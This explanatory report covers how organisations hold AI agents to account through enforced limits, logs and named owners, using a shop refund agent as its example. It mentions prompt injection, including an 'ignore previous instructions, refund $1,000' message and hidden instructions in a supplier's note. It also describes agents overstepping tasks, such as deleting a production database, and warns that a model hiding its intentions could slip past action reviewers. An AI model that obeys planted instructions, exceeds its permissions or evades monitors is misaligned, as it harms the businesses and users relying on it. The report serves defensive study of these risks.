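# Restricting, recording or naming an owner: three ways to hold AI agents to account

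## What are the three mechanisms, and what does accountability mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through software tools. Companies use agents to edit code, fill in forms, answer customers and move money, often without a person watching each step. An organisation can try to keep an agent in check by restricting in advance what it can do, recording its actions for later review, or making a named person responsible for it. None of the three amounts to accountability by itself under a definition that several recent papers on AI agents borrow from the study of public administration, although people tend to use the word for all of them.

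### From an answer to an action

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that generates text. A chatbot only shows that text to a reader. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs a person. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) gives a similar definition and excludes simple chatbots because the model in them does not control the sequence of steps. The boundary is blurry, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree: a system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer-term its goals are, and the less people specify how it should reach them.

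The text connects to the world through the tool call, a piece of structured output in which the model names a function (look up this order, send this email) and fills in the details. The model only proposes the call. The software around it, known as the harness, checks the proposal against any rules the operator has set, runs it and feeds the result back to the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) defines the harness as the infrastructure that mediates between model output and external action, keeps track of the work from one model call to the next, and limits what the model may do. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model works under. The wider sense is more useful here because it includes the agent's tools, its credentials and the record of its actions.

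A credential is a digital key, often a token from a login system, that proves to another system that whoever is making a request has permission to make it. Its scope determines what an agent can technically do, which may be much more than the user intended. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe a coding agent whose credentials give it access to an entire code repository. Those credentials determine which changes the agent can make, but not which changes the task allowed.

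OpenAI describes refund approval as a typical job for an agent because it involves exceptions and judgement that fixed rules handle badly. Its sample code includes an order agent with one tool for tracking orders and another for starting refunds. At an online shop with a customer-service agent like this, a customer might write that a kettle arrived broken. The model requests the order record, and the harness fetches it using the shop's credential. The model then compares the record with the refund policy and proposes a refund call that specifies an amount. The harness either blocks the call or passes it to the payment system, which sends the money.

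A chatbot given the same message might wrongly tell the customer that the shop owes a refund, but an employee would still have to approve the payment. An agent can issue the refund without anyone's approval. Shi and DiFranzo note that an agent changes the state of outside systems, where older automation only made recommendations, and that repeating the task does not undo the change; a second refund makes things worse. An agent can also take several consequential actions before anyone notices the first. Some customers will be dishonest, too. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender, which a chatbot without tools could not do.

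### Constraint, record-keeping and named ownership

A constraint is a limit, set before an action, that can stop the action from happening. The shop might issue the agent a credential that reaches the refund function and nothing else in the payment system. This would follow the rule of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task needs. The shop might also cap the amount that the harness will pass, or add an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds until people have some confidence in the agent. Instructing the model to be careful with money is weaker, because it may make a bad call less likely but does not stop one that the model proposes anyway.

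Record-keeping means storing what an agent did, with what authority and what result, so that people can review it later. The basic unit is the trace, the ordered record of one run with its tool calls and their results. Liu points out that the same record can serve for debugging, for audit and, with consent, for training. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report on agents that work across organisational boundaries, sets a more demanding standard. It asks for logs of handoffs between agents, intermediate outputs and relevant context, enough for investigators to reconstruct the events behind a failure. The choice of what to record comes before the run, and information that wasn't stored may be impossible to recover later.

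Named ownership means assigning an identified person who must answer for the agent's conduct. Unlike the other two mechanisms, it is not tied to a single moment. At the shop, the owner might be the head of customer service, who approves the launch, sets the refund cap, has recognised authority to switch the agent off, and explains what happened when a refund goes wrong. According to *Risks and Controls*, accountability can attach to roles that the organisation assigns in advance, so it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for governing the identities of AI systems, calls for every such identity to have a human owner who bears "genuine accountability", to prevent human oversight that exists only on paper.

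Ownership differs from attribution, which links an action to the agent that took it and to the person or organisation behind that agent. An owner has the job, and whatever powers come with it, before the event, while attribution supplies a name afterwards. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national identity system built for attribution. They divide the task into linking the action to the agent and linking the agent to a legal person, and they concede that this person may be a front for somebody else.

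Official documents separate the mechanisms in roughly the same way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers an agent's limits and permissions under one heading and making humans "meaningfully accountable" under another. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, list authorization, linking users to agents, and logging as separate areas of work. The match is not exact, because linking users to agents is closer to attribution than to ownership.

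### Bovens's account of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union and complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition, in which an actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a manager, a regulator, a court or an injured party.

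On this view, an actor gives an account in stages. It first tells the forum what it did. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and finally passes judgment. Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, even if nobody imposes them, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman, who in many countries cannot punish anybody, may still be very effective at getting people redress. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to apply the pressure.

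The definition excludes transparency and many forms of control, both of which matter for AI agents. Transparency is excluded because publishing information does not put it before a specific forum that will scrutinise it. Orders, budgets and laws steer conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify it, and Bovens writes that "not all forms of control are accountability mechanisms". He acknowledges that the line is not always clear in practice. Officials who expect questions later tend to adjust what they do now, so a procedure for reviewing past conduct can also prevent harm.

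Other scholars define accountability differently. Some define it as control, and they could correctly count a refund cap as accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The paper also reports a minimal consensus across the academic literature that accountability is about answerability, holds between parties, is retrospective, and concerns conduct and results. Bovens's definition fits this consensus, and it is useful here because it distinguishes between a limit, a record and a duty to answer, any of which can exist without the others.

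*No One to Blame* (2026) starts from Bovens's definition and follows later work in which developers and users are the actors who explain what software did, and regulators are among those who judge. Cranefield and Oren look further ahead, to software agents that could give accounts and demand them from one another. The refund agent can already produce a paragraph explaining a refund, but under the three mechanisms compared here, people and organisations still have the duty to justify the refund.

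The developer of the model, the supplier of the harness, the engineer who issued the credential and the manager who wrote the refund policy may all have contributed to one bad payment. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways a forum can deal with it: hold the organisation to account as a body, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Naming an owner is closest to starting at the top. It saves the forum a long search, but it assigns blame by position, and Bovens warns that the blame may then be out of proportion to what the person did.

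### The three mechanisms against the definition

Suppose the cap blocks a large refund. The shop has controlled its agent, but nobody has explained anything. If the customer was entitled to the money, the harness has reliably enforced the wrong outcome. The cap becomes part of an accountability relationship when a person has to justify it (why this amount, why no exception for expensive appliances) to someone who has the standing to object and some chance of getting it changed.

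Shi and DiFranzo apply Bovens directly to records, arguing that a log may be evidence within the procedure but is not the procedure itself. The shop's log can show when a refund call ran and for how much, but someone still has to ask why the policy allowed it, and someone has to be obliged to answer. Different forums also need different evidence. A developer wants the whole run with its errors, an auditor wants the permissions and the policy version then in force, and an affected customer may want only the one action, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get it corrected. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public artifacts about agents and found traces described far more often than any way to challenge what an agent had done.

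Naming an owner in a register identifies an actor but doesn't create a forum. If no superior, regulator, court or customer can question the head of customer service, naming them as owner changes nothing. Even a forum that does ask questions will learn little if the owner has no log to consult or no authority to change the cap. It also matters what the forum can bring about. Cranefield and Oren draw on work about public services that lists redress, compensation and guarantees against repetition alongside punishment. A customer whose refund went to a stranger probably cares more about getting the money than about a reprimand.

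### Where they compete

The three mechanisms compete partly over money and staff, and partly over delay. Engineers can't build approval screens and log-search tools at the same time, and an owner who takes the job seriously needs hours for it. An approval prompt holds up the task until a person responds, and Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune the prompts out when a task needs dozens of actions. When that happens, the shop gets little checking despite the delay.

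Lawmakers face a similar choice when they decide which duty to impose first. He et al. argue that only attribution carries legal force, because someone can watch everything an anonymous actor does and still have no defendant. They restrict the claim to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they come from Chinese state bodies and a company and are presenting an attribution system, but they are right that an injured party needs someone to claim against. That is not a reason to put less effort into prevention, since a shop that blocks a fraudulent refund has no need to sue.

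The least visible form of competition is substitution, where having one mechanism becomes a reason to skip another. Shi and DiFranzo warn that observability can replace accountability in this way, because detailed traces give an impression of answerability even when nobody has gained the power to intervene or obtain repair. Similarly, a team that trusts its refund cap may see no need for an owner, and an executive who has a named owner on file may treat the cap as the owner's responsibility.

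The technology does not force such a choice. The harness that checks a refund call against the cap can also record the call and its result, and the identity that limits the agent's access can label its entries in the log. He and colleagues describe prevention and transparency as complements to attribution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe how AI developers layer their safeguards, a strategy called defence-in-depth, so that harm may still be prevented when one layer fails. They also judged that secure identities, explicit permissions and auditable logs for agents were still at too early a stage to say whether they would work at scale. The layering argument supports combining the mechanisms, but it concerns preventing harm, so it applies better to constraints than to explanations. An owner who explains a Friday refund on Monday has not stopped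 that refund, though the cap may well be changed as a result before the next one.

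## How are an agent's actions restricted in advance, and where do restrictions fail?

A $100 refund cap written into the model's instructions only makes a larger refund less likely. If the harness enforces the cap instead, it blocks a call for a $150 refund regardless of why the model proposed it.

### Instructions and enforced limits

People who write rules for agents often can't tell whether they have written an instruction or an enforced limit. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public instruction files that developers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only about 4–16% of the security rules Yan extracted had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. A rule against running a particular command had one, because the harness can compare each command with a list. A rule against putting customer secrets in logs had none,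 because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no feedback about which one the software will enforce.

An agent can also lose its instructions during a long task, when the harness summarises the earlier conversation to save space. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints.

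Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tried to compare written rules and enforced restrictions directly. Three coding agents worked on tasks that contained a temptation, such as a destructive shortcut. In 90 runs, an enforced gate checked the agent's requests to the service it was using. Agents attempted a forbidden request in five of those runs, three without a file of written rules and two with one, and the gate blocked every attempt. With no gate and a file that contained no security rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Attempts were rare, and a scripting error removed the comparison Dhuri needed, so the experiment cannot show whether written rules make agents behave better. It does show that written rules can hurt performance, because one agent followed a rule that clashed with its task and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

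### One refund call, from proposal to payment

Suppose the model proposes to refund $45 to the customer with the broken kettle. Before the customer wrote, an administrator had already set some constraints by choosing the agent's tools and issuing its credential. Ideally, the administrator followed the rule of least privilege, which *SkillScope* (2026) takes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's work on ordinary computer programs.

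For an agent, that rule applies at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists which tools are available, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the recipient and amount, the data returned, and the authority an agent passes to another agent. A credential that works only for the refund function restricts the agent to that function but does not limit the amount it can refund. Adding an expiry time shortens the period in which anyone can misuse the credential, but does not change what it permits until then.

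The harness then checks the proposed call against an allow list, which names permitted tools or commands, and a deny list, which names forbidden ones. The organisation, the project and the user may all have written rules, and these may conflict. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends checking prohibitions first and letting them override permissions. The refund tool is on the shop's allow list, so the call passes, and it would pass even if the amount were $45,000. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks in which none checked the values inside a call by default, so a shop using one of them would have to add the cap itself.

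A spending cap compares the amount with a fixed number or a running total, while policy rules can check more. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". The gate uses no language model, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. If it rejects a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

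Other rules depend on what the agent has already done. *LEANGUARD* (2026) distinguishes cancelling a flight that has already departed, which violates a condition on the current state, from cancelling a flight before looking up its details, which violates a required order of steps. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant whose user asks it to refund the person who sent money last week. A fixed rule that always permitted the payment tool would expose the user to theft even when the agent was only summarising an inbox, while a rule that forbade the tool would block the refund. Sapien instead writes a new policy for each task. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions, and it can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear among last week's.

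If the rules do not determine whether a call is allowed, the harness can send it to a classifier, a model used to judge whether the action should go ahead. An approved call may then run inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. A coding agent that can run arbitrary commands needs much more isolation than an agent with two narrow functions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company limits its own coding agents to approved directories. Its network rules allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set some of these limits so that users cannot override them.

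Finally, the payment service checks the credential and may apply its own rules. This check still works if the harness is faulty, but many services accept any well-formed request with a valid credential.

### How an action classifier works

Fixed rules suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether an amount exceeds a cap. A classifier can handle vaguer questions, such as whether a request to "clean up old branches" permits an agent to delete copies of code that a whole team shares. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of a person. Tools that only read information run without this review, as do edits inside the project directory, which the developer can check afterwards. The classifier reviews commands, web requests and most other actions.

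The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for an action, and removes the results of earlier calls because they might contain an attacker's instructions. In a quick first pass, the classifier decides only whether to block the action, and it errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. The agent learns why a call was blocked and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person to step in.

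The second pass removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5% after the first pass to 0.4% after both. On a small sample of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to.

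Anthropic later strengthened the classifier after outside testers attacked it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and that in a separate trial it stopped many more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. The 7% does not replace the 17%, which measured an agent's misplaced initiative rather than deliberate attacks. Anthropic's earlier launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended running the agent in an isolated environment.

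OpenAI combines a sandbox for routine work with a separate agent that reviews requests to go outside it. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer takes over decisions a person would otherwise make and does not enlarge the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents an illustrative internal snapshot in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox without asking for a review.

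Both reviewers rely heavily on what the user asked for, which makes sense when the user is the developer who owns the code. But the refund agent's user is a customer, whose request does not authorise the shop to pay, so a classifier at the shop would have to judge each call mainly against the shop's own policy.

### A small refund policy and three requests

The shop could give the harness five rules to check before every call:

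1. The agent may look up orders and issue refunds. The harness blocks everything else.
2. The agent must look up an order before refunding it.
3. The money must go to the card that paid for the order.
4. The refund must not exceed $100, or the price paid minus any earlier refunds, whichever is lower.
5. The shop must have delivered the order within the last 30 days.

A customer writes that a $45 kettle, delivered six days ago, arrived broken. The agent looks up the order and proposes a $45 refund to the original card. The call satisfies all five rules, and the shop rightly pays.

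Another customer reports a faulty $60 toaster 28 days after delivery. The shop asks for a photograph, which arrives on day 32. The customer complained in time and is entitled to the money, but the harness blocks the refund because rule 5 counts the days from delivery to refund, and the order record has no field for the complaint date. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) makes the general point that enforcement depends on the information available at the checkpoint. The shop can add the missing date and rewrite the rule once somebody notices the problem.

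A third customer falsely claims that a $45 kettle arrived broken. The amount, card and delivery date are the same as in the honest kettle claim, so the harness allows the refund. No rule that uses only those fields can distinguish the two claims. The shop could ask for the kettle back before paying, which would deter some fraud but make honest customers wait.

### What runtime policies prevent, and what they cost

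Researchers have now tested several systems that check policies at run time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a tool that turns a company's written policy into fixed rules on tool calls. They tested it on simulated customer service, as Reddy and colleagues did with their own gate. Yu and colleagues also used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection). Tiffany and colleagues used both AgentDojo and Toolathlon, which has longer tasks across 32 applications. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) used invented office requests to test permissions that change with each task.

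| Test | Harm prevented | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, airline service | No separate figure | Tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline service | Calls breaking policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% | Success across repeated trials rose |
| Yu and colleagues, retail service | Calls breaking policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9% | No loss of task success |
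| Yu and colleagues, banking | Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 0% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |
| Tiffany and colleagues, AgentDojo | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks | Between 1 and 5 fewer of 97 tasks completed |
| Tiffany and colleagues, Toolathlon | Policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks | Success within a few percent of an unrestricted agent |
| Noyan, office requests | 84.4% of risk-weighted permissions removed | 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed |

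Blocking calls improved the airline results, which is surprising because it might be expected to reduce the work done. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures on their cheaper model were silent: the booking system accepted a change that the policy forbade and reported no error. A gate rejects such a change, which gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Nearly all of the improvement came from one gate, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% over the same number of runs, but Reddy and colleagues did not replicate that result, and both models are now well behind the best available.

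Violations fell in Yu and colleagues' study partly because the agent became more cautious. Without the gate, it made 353 calls that changed something, and 234 of them broke the policy. With the gate, it made 116 such calls, and three broke the policy. The violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8% under a looser reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation.

As with the toaster and the kettle, the rules in the banking test blocked a legitimate action and allowed dishonest ones. One compiled rule let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in past transactions. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate refused the legitimate payment along with the attacker's. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the attacker got the agent to pay somebody the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.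 Progent, a rival system that writes rules for each request, let 5.6% of attacks through in the same test and completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. The test had only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference between the two systems in tasks completed could be chance, and Progent's developers report a much smaller drop in completed tasks in their own tests.

Tiffany and colleagues use a harder test. They assume that an attacker already controls the agent and check whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. A plain list of allowed tools ruled out 83–87% of attacks on AgentDojo's short tasks. On the full set of long tasks, it ruled out only 32.4%, because the attacks used the same tools as the user's task, while Sapien ruled out 64.6%. Most of the attacks that Sapien permitted depended on the meaning of content, such as a false statement in a file the agent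 was supposed to write. With Sapien's checks, long tasks took an average of 679 seconds, compared with 548 for an unrestricted agent.

Noyan's figure needs more care because it measures access removed, weighted by risk, and includes permissions the system removed by mistake. Limits based on a department's role removed only 27.9% of the weighted total, so most of the reduction came from fitting access to the task. Noyan decided beforehand that a deployable system should deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, but this one did so in 21%.

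Errors can also arise when the rules are written. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the airline policy, 37% of the candidate rules could not work as written. In one case, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, until the user was authenticated. Their compiler catches faults like this before the rules take effect.

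### Why constraints fail

Agents often have more access than their task requires. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, deleted the company's production database. The agent's task concerned a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. In Railway's explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent used a token with access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its interface did not make clear which one to choose.

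Broad access is common partly because companies designed their permissions for employees. Noyan argues that fitting access to each task was impractical for people, so companies gave them whatever their role might require, and many now give agents the same. Agents may also pick a tool with broad access when a narrower one is available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents, in over 30% of cases, picked a tool with more privilege than they needed.

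The PocketOS deletion also went through a second route to the same data. Railway's dashboard, which people normally used, held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but an older programming interface deleted data immediately. Finding every route is harder when several organisations share a service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures can arise between different organisations' agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

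Harm can also build up from steps that are each permitted. Twenty false kettle claims cost the shop $900, although every refund is under the cap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks assembled from individually harmless calls and reports a success rate above 90%. A rule that tracks the running total would catch the kettle claims, but only if its author thought to add up refunds across customers. Other combinations are less obvious. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve somebody else's access. Reviewing each permission separately can miss this.

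Rules that forbid actions also can't prevent failures to act. If the refund agent promises a customer the money but never makes the call to issue it, the harness has nothing to block. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents on which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions.

Finally, people switch limits off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent interruptions push users towards modes with no enforced limits or rules that permit almost any command. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Limits that only an administrator can change prevent this, but they leave users stuck when a rule is wrong.

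### The case for putting constraint first

Records and explanations come too late if the harm cannot be undone. An owner who expects to be questioned may act in advance, but mostly by restricting what the agent can do. Removing access is especially dependable because, as Noyan argues, an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however capable or devious it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes least privilege its first principle. Under its division of work, developers limit permissions to the current task, companies deploying agents require fresh authorisation for anything outside that task, and cloud providers supply isolated environments.

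The main objection to constraints is that they cover only what somebody foresaw. Whoever wrote the constraint had to think of the right tool, route and field to check. This objection is strongest against detailed rules, such as the 30-day limit that blocked the toaster refund. Broader limits need less foresight. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. The delay allows time to undo a deletion, and nobody has to predict why an agent might delete a database.

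However, broad limits can block legitimate work. Noyan also tested bans on risky combinations of permissions as a fallback for when the task-based system fails. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5–13.6% of the weighted access and blocked 6–31% of legitimate tasks. Delaying a deletion does little harm, but a customer waiting for a refund would notice a delay.

The case for constraint is therefore strongest for actions that are hard to reverse and pass through a narrow tool, where the harness can check a payment's recipient and amount or hold back a deletion. It is weaker where the harm comes from the content of a permitted message or from a customer's false claim. A tighter cap would reduce the shop's loss on each false kettle claim, but it would also block more refunds that the shop owes.

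## Does it work to have a person approve each action?

The shop's 30-day rule blocked a toaster refund that the shop owed. The harness could instead show the refund call to an employee, who would see that the customer had complained in time and approve the payment. An approval prompt is partly a constraint, because the agent can't pay until someone approves, and partly an assignment of personal responsibility, because a particular employee made the decision. Unlike a fixed cap, it limits the agent only if that employee reads the request and knows enough to judge it.

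### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands. When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its automated classifier would become the default on most plans, it published a comparison of the classifier with user approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

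The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total by about half a percentage point. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but fatigue cannot explain why testers blocked so few commands even near the start.

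Real users show a similar pattern. They approve 97% of permission prompts, and they start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users have written a standing permission for shell commands, often one broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them, though some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different design.

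Anthropic also compared manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged all of these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

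This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems raised more false alarms about sessions with the classifier, its percentage would fall even if safety were the same.

### Could the classifier simply take over?

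Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. Developers might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. The company also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which suggests this is a small problem, but that test used different data and an earlier version of the classifier.

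Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting planted instructions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier post, it conceded that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. The experiment measured people clicking through a stream of prompts, so it provides little evidence about an engineer who sets aside half an hour for one database change.

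The dangerous commands in the experiment were also obvious. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of a task vague. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well. The automated checkers approved most actions that went too far: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code, and 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex.

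Of those 143 actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or in anything the agent's tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the missing limits, for example that the agent could delete only this user's files in the development area. Judging the same actions again, the checkers missed 8–26%, compared with 67–92% without the sentence. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence included, none proposed an action outside the limits.

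The user in the file-deletion task knew whose files they meant, but the checker had no way to determine this. That is a good reason to ask the user, and it favours asking once about the limits of the job over asking about each deletion. However, Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would probably write less complete ones.

### Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions

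People let agents overreach even when they see only a few prompts, so fatigue does not seem to be the whole problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, spending about eight seconds on each prompt. They let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but approved a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some of these approvals may not be mistakes, because a user who agrees to the phone call has authorised it, even if the original task did not include it.

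For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants saw fewer prompts than the first group but blocked 53.9% of the overreach, which was no better. A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. That figure is less reliable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

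One possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A developer approving an agent's commands may see fifty harmless ones in a row, a longer run than the ten correct suggestions used to establish the radiologists' trust.

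Training does not remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Consulting the AI was optional, but doctors who received advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received unaltered advice. Diagnosing a patient is a different task from approving a command, so the size of the effect may differ.

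### What the prompt shows

Approvers often lack the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

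*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an approval prompt that is accurate in every detail but still misleading. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the person reading the prompt can see the problem only if they know what went into the file several steps earlier.

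Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such decisions each, half of them unsafe, with one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
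| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

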